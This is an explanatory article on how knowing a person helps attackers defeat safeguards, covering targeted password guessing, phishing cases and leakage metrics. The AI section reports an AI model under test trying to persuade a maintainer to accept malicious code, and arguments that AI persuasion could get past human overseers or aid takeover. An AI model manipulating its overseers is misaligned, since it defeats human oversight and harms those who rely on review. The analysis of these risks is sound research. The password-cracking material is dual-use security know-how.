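# Can knowing the human target replace technical skill in defeating safeguards?

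## What does it mean to replace technical skill with knowledge of a person?

An attacker can guess a password by trying every possible string of characters until one works, or by trying what the account's owner would probably have picked, such as a common word, a name with a birth year, or a small change to a password the owner already uses elsewhere. The 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard can form about 6.6 quadrillion eight-character strings, so trying them all requires a great deal of computing power and a system that doesn't limit attempts. Guessing the owner's likely choices can work without either, but it requires knowing something about people in general or about this owner in particular.

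*Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested the second method on ten large sets of real passwords. The strongest guessing models used one password the user had on another site, plus personal facts such as a name or birthday. Within 100 attempts, they guessed the passwords of more than 73% of ordinary users and more than 32% of those the researchers classed as security-savvy. The limit of 100 is realistic. According to Lancaster University (2016), where one of the researchers worked, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then telling internet services to allow no more than 100 attempts in 30 days. Someone guessing blindly at a random eight-character string would have about a 1 in 66 trillion chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. That comparison is somewhat unfair because few people choose random strings, but it shows that people's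 predictability makes a safeguard that depends on them weaker than its mathematics suggests.

A safeguard is anything meant to stop an unauthorised or harmful action, whether a technical barrier, such as encryption, or a person's decision, such as a manager's signature on a payment. Technical skill is the ability to defeat a safeguard by computation, software or engineering, without relying on how any person behaves. How much of that skill can an attacker replace by knowing the person involved? The answer matters for AI because developers and governments now test AI models for dangerous abilities, and have to decide how to divide that effort between skill with people and skill with machines.

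### Where the person comes in

A safeguard can depend on a person to choose a secret, respond to a message, or approve or check work. An attacker faces different demands in each case.

The secret is usually a password, though Bonneau (2012), in a Cambridge thesis on human-chosen secrets, also studied banking PINs and answers to personal knowledge questions. The user chooses the secret before the attack begins and the attacker can't change it, so the attacker's whole task is to predict it.

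Phishing is a familiar example of an attack that depends on how the target responds to a message. One definition in NIST's glossary covers "authentic-looking—but bogus—e-mails" that ask for information or send the reader to a fake website. Because the attacker's words affect what the target does, the attacker has to predict how the target would react to several possible messages and choose one. Knowing what the target did in the past is not enough to do this.

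Another kind of target is the overseer, someone whose checking or approval is itself the safeguard, such as an accountant who releases a payment, a maintainer who accepts new code into a shared software project, or a researcher who reads an AI model's work before anyone uses it. An overseer expects to judge what comes in, can ask questions, and can refuse without giving a reason. But an overseer may deal with the same requester hundreds of times, and each decision reveals something about what gets through. Humans are no longer the only attackers who target overseers. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how an AI model under test in mid-2026 tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code.

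Side information is what the attacker knows about a target in any of these roles that improves a guess or a message, such as a birth date or an old password. Theory of mind, by contrast, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to other people and use these to predict how they will behave. Password guessing needs little theory of mind. The model in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) takes a user's leaked password and predicts another of the user's passwords character by character, using patterns in how other people altered theirs. It does not represent what the user believes or wants. Getting a false report past a careful reviewer seems to need much more theory of mind, because success depends on what the reviewer already knows and will think to check.

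Social engineering means getting past security by deceiving or pressuring a person. It covers the message and the approval, but not guessing a password, which involves no contact with the victim. Official usage is often narrower. Most of the definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry concern tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, which leaves out the overseer who reveals nothing but approves the wrong thing. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, contrasts social engineering with technical intrusion, noting that even a hardened system is vulnerable when an attacker can deceive the people authorized to use it.

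### People in general and one person in particular

"Knowing the target" can mean two quite different things. A population model is a prediction of what people in general choose or do. An individual model is a prediction about one particular person, built from facts about that person. In the password literature the corresponding terms are trawling, which means trying likely passwords across many accounts, and targeted guessing, which means going after one user with side information about that user. *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark for password-guessing software, treats the second as the first with personal information added. In symbols, a population model estimates P(x), the probability that a user's password is x, and an individual model estimates P(x | s), the same probability given side information s. (The vocabulary is not uniform. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) treats "online" guessing,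 against a live login page, as always targeted, while other researchers measure online trawling as well.)

An attacker can do a lot with the population model alone. Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo! users and estimated that they gave fewer than 10 bits of security against an online trawling attack. Ten bits is the strength of a secret drawn at random from 1,024 equally likely values; a random eight-character string has about 53. The estimate applies to an attacker who will settle for the weakest accounts, whoever owns them, so it does not mean that any given user's password would be guessed within a thousand tries.

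Knowing which group a user belongs to helps an attacker only a little. Bonneau compared dozens of subpopulations, grouped by traits such as age, nationality and language, and found that switching from the best general password list to one made for the group never more than doubled the attack's efficiency. Facts about the individual can help much more, as shown by the 73% success rate that Wang and colleagues reached with an old password and some personal details. But the success rate depends heavily on which facts the attacker has. Li and Wang used only one leaked password per user and excluded cases where the user had reused it exactly. Within 100 attempts, their model guessed 25.40% of common users' passwords and 10.26% of security-savvy users'. These rates are much lower, but still high enough to be a serious threat.

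Obtaining side information can also take technical skill. An old password generally reaches an attacker through a data breach, and whoever carried out the breach used some of the skill that an individual model appears to make unnecessary. An attacker who buys or downloads the leak still needs less skill of their own.

The choice between a population model and an individual model depends on whether the attacker can choose the victim. A criminal who wants any thousand accounts can rely on the population model and move on from anyone who resists. An attacker who needs a particular executive's account cannot, and neither can an AI system whose work goes to a particular reviewer, so an individual model would be most useful in these cases. However, such a model may be hard to build, and results from passwords may not carry over. In studies cited by Li and Wang, between 20% and 59% of users reused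 passwords exactly, but it is much less clear that people repeat their responses so exactly when someone argues with them.

### Substitute, supplement or dead end

Knowledge of a person might substitute for technical skill, add to it, or be useless without it. These are separate claims, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as though it supported another.

The 2020 Twitter hack is a clear case of substituting knowledge of a person for technical skill. The attackers made phone calls pretending to be from the company's IT department, and got access that let them take over any user's account. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported that the attackers used "no malware, no exploits, and no backdoors", as quoted by IT World Canada.

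Substitution can also be partial. *When Privacy meets Security* (2013), an early paper on using personal information to crack passwords, distinguishes between making guesses faster, for instance with specialised hardware, and needing fewer of them. If the attacker has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on a private machine, the two are interchangeable, because halving the number of guesses saves as much time as doubling the speed. A live login page, however, sets a guess budget, the number of attempts it allows before it locks or slows the attacker. If that budget is 100, the attacker can improve the odds only by choosing better guesses, not by using faster hardware.

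A 2022 attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, illustrates both of the other claims. The attackers sent employees messages that led to a fake login page. iTnews' *Twilio phishers went after Cloudflare, but failed* reports that they had also set the page up to relay the short-lived one-time codes that employees typed in, which Cloudflare said would defeat most two-factor authentication. This is addition, because the deception obtains the code and the software lets the attackers use it before it expires.

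A phishing attack on Cloudflare failed even though three employees fell for the messages. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) explains that every employee needed a physical security key to reach the company's applications. Such a key responds only to the genuine site's address, so a fake page cannot collect a response to pass on. The attackers had correctly predicted how those three people would act, but they gained nothing because they had no technical means of defeating the key. Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company.

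The value of understanding people therefore depends heavily on the safeguards behind them. Roughly the same kind of skill was nearly all the attackers needed at Twitter, but it didn't get them through Cloudflare's login page. Cloudflare's security keys blocked only that route. The fake login page also downloaded remote-access software, and if an employee had installed it, the attackers would have had full control of that machine despite the security key.

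The claims also need different evidence. If an experiment gives every attacker the same tools and finds that messages based on personal facts fool more people, the result supports addition. Evidence for substitution would have to show that a less skilled attacker who knows the target succeeds as often as a more skilled one who does not, and few studies are designed to make that comparison. Evidence that deception works against people with no technical barrier behind them also doesn't show how well it would work against people who have one.

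### Why the question matters for AI

People worried that an AI system might talk its way past a safeguard before such systems existed. In two role-plays in 2002, Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The participants withheld the transcripts, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If he is right, the substitution claim becomes urgent, because an AI system could get past human safeguards before it had the skill to get past technical ones. Tadepalli sees a danger for human control of AI, because an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act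 in the world on its own.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that present AI is within the human range at manipulation and social influence, and could soon go well beyond the best humans. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean meaningfully better than the most gifted human politicians and diplomats on several important dimensions, rather than able to hypnotise people. Linch argues that superhuman manipulation would play a central part in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. It could also do great harm without a takeover, by leading people to false beliefs just when they have to make decisions about advanced AI, or by locking in preferences they would not have reached on reflection.

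Linch's very broad definition includes lying, selective truth, emotional pressure and changing what people think others will do, and excludes only unskilled coercion and unskilled financial inducement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction matters for safeguards because an overseer who is persuaded by good reasons to approve sound work is doing the job properly.

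Whether persuasion will come first is disputed. The LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that persuading others has long affected human reproductive success, so evolution has probably already optimised human minds well for it, but not for mathematics. The post's guess is that superhuman mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, though it acknowledges that existing models' persuasiveness is evidence against this. Since drafting most of the argument, Linch has also come to think superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to precede fully automated AI research.

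On one reading, part of Altman's prediction has already come true. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and found AI systems reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers attribute the advantage to how quickly the AI supplied information and how much it supplied. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Supplying a lot of information quickly requires no facts about the particular listener, so the result is evidence of skill with people but not, by itself, evidence that the AI modeled the individual listener.

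The effects are hard to find outside the laboratory. Tadepalli cites a 2026 US election campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and suggests that experiments make persuasion easy because the participants have agreed to pay attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives real-world effects more weight than the experiments and puts present AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader. These findings are somewhat reassuring about elections but less so about overseers, whose job is to read messages that a voter could ignore.

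## How can the saving be measured?

For a secret such as a password, researchers can measure the saving by counting how many guesses an attacker needs with and without some piece of knowledge. Persuasion has no list of possible answers to work through, so researchers usually measure the difference in success rates instead. The two measures are closely related.

### Counting guesses

Suppose an attacker ranks all the possible secrets from most to least likely and tries them in that order. The chance of success within k guesses is the sum of the first k probabilities, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ. The same list also gives the number of guesses needed to reach a given success rate, such as 20%. Bonneau calls such measures partial guessing metrics, because they describe an attacker willing to give up on the hardest accounts. The chance of success within k guesses suits a live login page, where the system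 limits the number of guesses, while the number of guesses needed suits a stolen password file, where the attacker decides when to stop.

The average number of guesses needed to find a password is a poor measure because, as Bonneau shows, a handful of unusual users can make it absurdly high. In the passwords leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009, just over twenty of some 32 million users appeared to have random 128-bit strings. Those users alone push the average to at least 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, far more than any real attacker would try.

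An invented example shows how the partial metrics work. Each user of a system chooses a four-digit code. For 20% of users, the code is their own birthday, written as day and month, which gives 365 equally common options (ignoring 29 February). The other 80% choose at random from all 10,000 codes. Three attackers each want a 20% chance of getting into one account.

An attacker who knows nothing about people tries codes in random order and needs 2,000 guesses. An attacker with a population model knows that many people use birthdays. Each date code has a probability of 0.2/365 + 0.8/10,000, or about 0.063%, while every other code has a probability of 0.008%. Trying the dates first therefore reaches 20% after 319 guesses. An attacker who knows this particular target's birthday needs only one guess, which is right 20.008% of the time. (The extra 0.008% comes from users who chose at random and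 happened to land on their own birthday.)

Now suppose the system locks the account after ten wrong guesses. Bonneau treats ten as a reasonable benchmark for online guessing, though there was no standard in 2012. Usability researchers recommended ten, US federal guidelines recommended three, and many systems had no limit. The attacker who knows only that people like dates can try ten of them, which gives a 0.63% chance of success. The attacker who knows the birthday gets in 20.08% of the time, almost always on the first guess. A guess limit only blocks later guesses, so it offers little protection when the first guess has a substantial chance of being right.

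The limit is also much less effective against an attacker who targets many accounts. An attacker who tried ten dates on each of 1,000 accounts, without knowing anyone's birthday, would expect to open about six.

### What one fact is worth

In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith proposed a measure that we can use to calculate how much of the third attacker's success is due to the birthday. Smith was studying computer programs whose visible output reveals something about a secret input, but the mathematics works equally well when the "output" is a fact about a person.

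Let X be the secret and Y the side information. Smith defines the vulnerability of the secret, V(X), as the probability of its most likely value, which is the chance that the best single guess is right. V(X|Y) is the same chance once the attacker has seen Y, averaged over everything Y might turn out to be. The information leaked is then

log₂ [ V(X|Y) / V(X) ].

This is called min-entropy leakage, and each bit doubles the attacker's chance of guessing right the first time. In the example, V(X) is 0.063% and V(X|Y) is 20.008%, which is about 319 times as high. The birthday therefore leaks log₂ 319, or about 8.3 bits.

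In the population model, knowing that people like dates raises the chance of a correct first guess from 0.01% to 0.063%, which by the same arithmetic is worth about 2.7 bits. So about a quarter of the 11 bits that separate the ignorant attacker from the well-informed one come from knowing people in general, and the rest come from knowing this person. This split depends entirely on the invented numbers. The next section examines the split for real passwords.

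Bits also allow a rough comparison between knowledge and technical skill when the attacker has a stolen file, because better guesses and faster hardware can then substitute for each other. For an attacker who accepts a 20% chance of success, knowing the target's birthday helps as much as a machine 319 times faster.

Before Smith's paper, most researchers measured leaks with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a secret when each question can cover any set of possibilities, such as "is it one of these 5,000 codes?" At a login page, an attacker can only test one code at a time, so Shannon entropy can be badly misleading about how hard a code is to guess. In the birthday example, it falls from about 12.9 bits to about 11.4 when the attacker learns the date. That loss of about 1.6 bits looks minor, but an attacker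 who knows the date gets in one time in five.

Smith argues against Shannon entropy by comparing two programs. Given a random 16-bit secret, the first reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the last three bits. An attacker who sees the first program's output can guess the secret at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second. Yet by Shannon's measure the second program leaks more, at 3 bits compared with about 2.2. Min-entropy leakage ranks them correctly, at about 13 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

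A measure based on a single guess can also be used for a system that allows ten. According to Smith, m guesses succeed with probability at most m times V, the chance that the best single guess is right. If V is 0.063%, ten guesses have at most a 0.63% chance of success, whatever order the attacker uses. If V is 20%, the bound for ten guesses is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success.

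### Payoffs other than one correct guess

Attackers may have several attempts at guessing a secret, profit from a guess that is nearly right, or lose something when they guess wrong. Alvim and others introduced g-leakage in 2012 to cover these cases. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues developed it further in 2014 in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*.

A gain function, g(w, x), replaces "right or wrong" with the attacker's gain from taking action w when the truth is x. Without side information, the attacker chooses the one action with the highest average gain. With side information, they can choose the best action for each thing they might learn. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the average gain with side information to the average gain without it. If the gain is 1 for an exact guess and 0 for anything else, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy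 leakage.

This scheme can include a guess budget. For a budget of ten, the action is a set of ten codes, and the payoff is 1 if the set contains the right code. The table applies this to the birthday example with several budgets.

| Guesses allowed | Random order | Dates first | Target's birthday known | Worth of the birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 20.01% | 8.3 bits |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.63% | 20.08% | 5.0 bits |
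| 100 | 1.00% | 6.28% | 20.80% | 1.7 bits |
| 365 | 3.65% | 22.92% | 22.92% | 0 bits |

Knowing the birthday helps less as the number of allowed guesses grows. After 365 guesses it doesn't help at all, because an attacker using the population model has also tried every date by then. A 50% chance of success takes 3,750 guesses with or without the birthday. A claim that a fact about a person "saves" a certain amount of effort is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts the system allows.

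We can also calculate an upper limit on a fact's value without knowing what the attacker wants. A theorem that Alvim and colleagues call the Miracle Theorem limits the g-leakage for every prior belief and every gain function with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the birthday example the limit is the same 8.3 bits, so learning the birthday can multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most about 319 under any such gain function.

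Ratios can mislead, however. Alvim and colleagues imagine a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a fault that reveals one random user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. The chance of guessing the password of one user, of the guesser's choice, rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Both are increases of 10 bits, but only the second would matter. They therefore also define additive leakage, the payoff with the information minus the payoff without it. By that measure, the first increase is negligible and the second is about 0.999.

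The difference between two success rates can also mislead. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 are both increases of 0.3, but Alvim and colleagues regard the second as far more significant because it turns an attack that almost never works into one that often does. It makes sense to report both rates so that readers can compare them.

### From guesses to messages

Additive leakage carries over to persuasion almost unchanged. The action is now a message, the unknown is what kind of person the target is, and the payoff is the chance that the message works. The value of targeting is

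E[ max over messages of success given the target ] − max over messages of E[ success ],

where E means the average over all targets. The first term is the average success rate when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the success rate of the best single message sent to everyone. Decision theorists know the same quantity as the expected value of perfect information.

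Suppose a population has two equally common types of people. Message A succeeds with 30% of the first type and 10% of the second, and message B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message succeeds 20% of the time, while sending each type the message that works better on it succeeds 30% of the time, so the value of targeting is 0.10. The gain shrinks if one type is much more common. If 90% of people are the first type, sending A to everyone already succeeds 28% of the time, and targeting adds only 0.02.

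Suppose message B instead succeeds with 20% of the first type and 5% of the other. The two types still respond very differently, but A is better for both, so targeting has no value. An attacker who knows everyone's type would send the same message as one who knows no one's type. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) contains a similar result about secrets. If Alice knows something that Bob doesn't but follows his strategy anyway, she does no better than he would have expected to do.

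Shchetkina and Berman (2024) give a marketing example in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, in which a shop can text its customers either that a sale ends today or that only a few items are left. In their first hypothetical experiment, average spending is 24.5 with one message and 26.5 with the other, and choosing each customer's message by income raises the average to 26.9. In their second, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and choosing by income adds nothing. The effect of switching messages varies just as much from customer to customer in both experiments, but in the second, one message is so much better on average that it produces more spending at every income level.

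They also find that the gain depends heavily on whether the same people fall for every message. If they do, choosing between messages helps the attacker little. Knowing the targets could still help an attacker choose victims. In the example where A is best for everyone, the attacker could approach only the type that gives in 30% of the time. The value of targeting leaves out this benefit because it takes the targets as given, so it better suits an attacker who must get past a particular person.

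Shchetkina and Berman tested their model on two large field experiments by Milkman and others, which tried 22 and 19 ways of encouraging people to get flu vaccinations. Personalization improved on the best single message by 4% in one experiment and 18% in the other. These are relative gains, so a 30% success rate would rise to about 31% or 35%. Shchetkina and Berman attribute much of the difference to the second experiment having more relevant facts about each person. This is some evidence that side information matters for persuasion as well as for guessing, although encouraging people to get a flu shot is very different from deceiving someone who is on guard.

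The comparison with the best single message is essential. In the example where A is better for everyone, A succeeds 20% of the time on average and B 12.5%. An experiment that compared "targeted" messages with randomly chosen ones would find success rates of 20% and about 16%. The difference might be attributed to targeting, even though it came entirely from sending the better message.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2022 experiment on political advertising, described in the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested many video ads on more than 23,000 people, then showed more than 5,000 others either the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or one that a machine learning model had chosen for them. Targeting on a single attribute, such as party affiliation, was as much as 70% more persuasive than the best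 single ad, but adding more attributes brought no further benefit. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies the ads covered. In terms of this section's formula, most of the available gain came from knowing one fact about which group a person belonged to, which is much less than a model of the individual.

### What the formulas leave out

All these measures assume that the attacker's predictions are correct. Bonneau's model gives the attacker complete knowledge of how often people choose each password. This makes sense for a defender planning for the worst, but few real attackers know that much. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argued in *Belief in Information Flow* (2005) that measuring an attacker's uncertainty is not enough, because an attacker can become more certain of something false. They proposed measuring the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs instead.

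Mistakes matter more for messages than for guesses. If the birthday in the attacker's files is wrong for 30% of targets, the first guess succeeds about 14% of the time instead of 20%, which is still far better than guessing without it. In the two-message example, an attacker whose profiles put people in the right type 75% of the time succeeds with 25% of them, which loses half the value of targeting. If the profiles are right only 40% of the time and the attacker trusts them, the success rate is 18%, which is worse than sending everyone the same message. This happens in practice too. Shchetkina and Berman cite a 2023 study by Smith and others (not the Smith of min-entropy leakage) in which targeting by machine learning did between 31% worse and 15% better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data available.

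The formulas also leave out the effort of getting side information. Finding a birthday might take an hour of searching, while a computer can test 319 guesses against a stolen file almost instantly, so the 8.3 bits aren't worth collecting. At a login page with a limit of ten guesses, they may well be worth it, because the attacker has no other way to raise the odds. Alvim and colleagues suggest stating payoffs in money, so that the additive leakage is the most an attacker should be willing to pay for the information. If getting into the account is worth $100, the birthday is worth about $19 with ten guesses.

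The risk of being noticed also matters. Smith compares the program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight with another that always reveals everything except the last three bits. Both give an attacker about a one in eight chance of guessing right first time, so they have almost the same min-entropy leakage. If the attacker gets eight guesses, the second program is clearly worse, because the attacker is certain to succeed. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first might be worse, because the attacker can tell when the secret has come out and guess only then.

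A gain function can include a penalty for getting caught, if someone can estimate it. Suppose the attacker in the birthday example gets one guess and incurs a penalty if it is wrong. The attempt is worthwhile for an attacker who knows the birthday if the penalty is less than about a quarter of the prize, but for one who knows only that people like dates, the penalty must be less than about 1/1,600 of the prize.

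The saving is harder to measure over repeated contact. Smith points out that asking "is the secret 500?" and asking "is the secret at least 500?" each leak one bit about a uniformly random secret. Sixteen questions of the first kind rule out at most 16 values of a 16-bit secret, but sixteen well-chosen questions of the second kind can identify it completely. A login page allows only the first kind. A person who explains why they turned down a request may give answers closer to the second kind, so a measurement from one message could seriously understate what an attacker learns over many.

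Finally, an attacker's gain and a defender's loss are not always equal. Mardziel, Alvim and Hicks (2014), in *Adversary Gain vs. Defender Loss in Quantified Information Flow*, show that the usual measures assume they are, and extend those measures to defenders who have goals besides making the attacker fail. For example, under the ten-guess limit, an attacker who uses all ten guesses and fails has gained nothing, but the account's owner is locked out.

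## How much does knowing how people choose passwords save a guesser?

An attacker who tries the ten most popular passwords on every account will open about 1% of them, according to Bonneau's analysis of almost 70 million Yahoo! users. The attacker needs no information about individual owners. Ten guesses at a random eight-character password would almost never succeed.

Knowing what people tend to choose also saves a lot of work for an attacker who has stolen a password file and wants to open half the accounts in it. Bonneau estimates that opening half takes about as much work as guessing random 20-bit strings, of which there are about a million. Random eight-character strings would take billions of times more work. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The science of password guessing* (2012), a blog post about the same research, gives a range of 15 to 25 bits for most sets of passwords. Even at 25 bits,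 the work is about 200 million times less than for random eight-character strings.

Real attackers have to estimate each password's popularity from earlier leaks, and some do it much better than others. Bonneau cites two studies of the same stolen MySpace passwords, done three years apart. The second was about a hundred times more efficient simply because it used a better word list.

Knowing the target's group helps a guesser a little, and how much it helps varies with language. With 1,000 guesses per account, the general list of popular passwords opened 7.9% of English speakers' accounts, and a list made from English speakers' own passwords opened 8.0%. For French speakers, using their own list raised the share from 5.0% to 10.0%, one of the largest gains. Lists made from men's and women's passwords differed so little that Bonneau thinks real attackers are unlikely to bother with separate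 ones.

### How software ranks likely passwords

A list of leaked passwords runs out, so attackers also need to predict passwords that nobody has leaked yet. Researchers have developed several kinds of model for this. All of them learn from leaked passwords and estimate a probability for every possible string.

A probabilistic grammar treats a password as a pattern, such as six letters followed by two digits, filled in with parts. To estimate a password's probability, the model counts how often each pattern occurs in the training data and how often each pair of digits fills the last two places, then multiplies the resulting probabilities. Suppose 5% of passwords have this pattern, 4% of two-digit endings are "12", and the attacker's dictionary contains 10,000 six-letter words, which the model treats as equally likely. Any one of those words followed by "12" then has a probability of 0.05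 × 0.04 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 5 million. Weir and others introduced this approach in 2009. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025), it cracked between 28% and 129% more passwords than a standard cracking program.

A Markov model works one character at a time. It estimates the probability of each character from the few before it, so a "q" makes a "u" much more likely. A neural network can do the same with everything typed so far:

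P(password) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂) × …

where c₁ is the first character, c₂ the second, and so on. This lets it learn patterns that a grammar's designer never thought of, such as a link between how a password starts and how it ends.

Neural networks don't always beat simpler methods. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, compared several models on the passwords leaked from RockYou. With ten million guesses, PassGPT, a neural network trained only on passwords, found 4.25% of the test passwords, while Hashcat, a cracking program that applies hand-written rules to a dictionary, found 4.65%. With 100 million guesses, PassGPT found 19.37%, almost three times as many as an earlier kind of neural network, but the comparison has no Hashcat result for that many guesses.

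These rates look very low compared with Bonneau's because the researchers removed every test password that also appeared in the training data. That removed nearly all the popular passwords, so the test measures how well a model guesses unusual ones. An attacker needs that ability to crack a stolen password file, but not when limited to ten guesses.

### What personal facts add

In 2014, attackers published about 131,000 passwords from 12306, China's railway ticket website, along with their owners' names, birth dates, email addresses, phone numbers, account names and national ID numbers. *A Study of Personal Information in Human-chosen Passwords and Its Security Implications* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2016) found at least one of these facts in 60.1% of the passwords. Birth dates, account names and real names each appeared in more than a fifth, while phone numbers appeared in fewer than 3%. About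 one password in ten consisted entirely of one such fact.

The researchers then built Personal-PCFG, a probabilistic grammar with extra parts for "name", "birth date" and other personal details. They trained it on half the users to estimate how often people combine these parts, then guessed the other half's passwords by filling in each target's details. Within five guesses, it found 4.8% of passwords, while an ordinary grammar found 0.9%. The ordinary grammar needed about 2,000 more guesses to find as many.

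The advantage was about as large for an attacker with a stolen file. Personal-PCFG found as many passwords with 500,000 guesses as the ordinary grammar did with more than 200 million, so personal facts helped this attacker as much as a computer 400 times faster would have. In both comparisons, they reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of roughly 400, or about 8.6 bits.

The saving depends on how the site stored its passwords. A careful site adds a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so an attacker has to test guesses on each account separately. Without salts, an attacker can check one general guess against every account in the file at once, while a guess built from one person's birthday is useful for only one account. Gathering personal facts could then be a poor use of time for someone who wants many accounts, though those facts would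 still help against a particular person.

The 12306 data may also exaggerate how much people rely on personal facts. The attackers reportedly collected it by trying usernames and passwords from other leaks, so it would contain only people who had reused a password. These people may be more likely than others to use a name or birthday in their passwords. Both grammars also used a dictionary taken from the test passwords, which makes their success rates higher than a real attacker's would be.

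### What an old password adds

An old password is much more useful to an attacker than a birthday, largely because so many people reuse passwords. Li and Wang's model, KNNGuess, is given only one leaked password per user. It always tries that password first, then variations on it. The table shows how often it succeeded, with and without the users who had reused their password exactly.

| Guesses | Common users, exact reuse excluded | Common users, exact reuse included | Security-savvy users, exact reuse excluded | Security-savvy users, exact reuse included |
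|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.72% | 42.98% | 5.91% | 22.95% |
| 100 | 25.40% | 47.10% | 10.26% | 26.61% |
| 1,000 | 30.62% | 50.72% | 15.89% | 31.24% |

With exact reuse included, ten guesses opened 43% of common users' accounts, compared with about 1% for the ten most popular passwords in Bonneau's study. The studies covered different websites, so the comparison is rough, but I don't expect that to explain a gap this large.

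The users are labeled "security-savvy" because they had accounts at 000Webhost, a hosting service whose customers are mostly web administrators, rather than because anyone tested their knowledge. They reused passwords unchanged less often than most of the common users did, but ten guesses per account still opened almost a quarter of them.

The success rate of more than 73% that Wang and colleagues reported for their system, TarGuess, in 2016 almost certainly includes exact reuse, so it probably doesn't show that guessing has become less effective since then. Li and Wang tested a version of TarGuess that uses only an old password. With exact reuse excluded, it guessed 20.92% of common users' passwords within 100 attempts. The 73% came from versions that also used some personal facts. If that rate excluded exact reuse too, those few facts would have had to add more than 50 percentage points.

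The fairer comparison is therefore between TarGuess's 73% and KNNGuess's 47.10%, or between 32% and 26.61% for security-savvy users. TarGuess's remaining lead could come from the personal facts, the websites it was tested on, or both.

On the same test data, better modelling has brought fairly modest gains. With exact reuse excluded, the version of TarGuess that uses an old password guessed 20.92% of passwords within 100 attempts, Pass2Edit 23.46% and KNNGuess 25.40%. *Pass2Edit* (2023) reports a similar 24.2% for common users. Ten years of research added about 4.5 percentage points, much less than an attacker gains by having the old password.

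*MDIGuess* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combined old passwords, personal facts and general password statistics in one model. Across eight tests, the model guessed an average of 35.14% of passwords within 1,000 attempts. This is higher than any of KNNGuess's results with exact reuse excluded, but lower than most of its 1,000-guess results with exact reuse included, so the average alone doesn't establish which model is better. In some of the tests, the paper also measured the gain from adding general password statistics when the model already had an old password and personal facts, and it was only 0.87% to 1.39%.

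### PINs and security questions

Li and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 banking customers in which Bonneau and others found that people also often use birth dates in their four-digit bank card PINs. Bonneau's group estimated that a thief who knows the owner's birth date could guess the PIN of a card from one in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets, depending on whether the bank bans weak PINs such as 1234. That is about 6% to 9%, well below the 20% in the invented code example, but the thief often doesn't have to look up the birth date because it is in the wallet.

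The answers to security questions are often surnames, such as a mother's maiden name. Bonneau compared the surnames of Facebook users with Yahoo! passwords. An attacker who makes only a few guesses on each of many accounts guesses more passwords than surnames, because the most popular passwords are more common than the most popular surnames. A long search works better against surnames, because there are far fewer unusual surnames than unusual passwords.

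This comparison covers only an attacker who knows nothing about the target. The true answer to a security question is a fact about someone's life that relatives know and strangers may be able to look up. An attacker who finds it has the secret and doesn't need a model of how people choose. Users can avoid this by making up a false answer, but they then have to remember it like another password.

### Are language models good guessers?

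A large amount of ordinary text contains the names, words, dates and phrases that people put into passwords. Training a language model on such text might help it guess passwords, but the evidence so far is weak.

Rehman and colleagues gave three small language models profiles of 20,000 invented people, with names, birth dates and hobbies, and asked for ten likely passwords for each person. None of the models was specially trained on passwords. The best model found 1.34% of the passwords, and only when the researchers ignored capital letters and symbols. Simple methods, such as joining two personal facts, found more than 20%.

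This is very weak evidence about the language models of late 2026. The largest model tested had only about a billion parameters. More importantly, the people were invented, so no human chose the passwords, and a model that understood real people perfectly might still have done badly. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates for the same rule-based method, 21.9% in one place and 33.07% in another.

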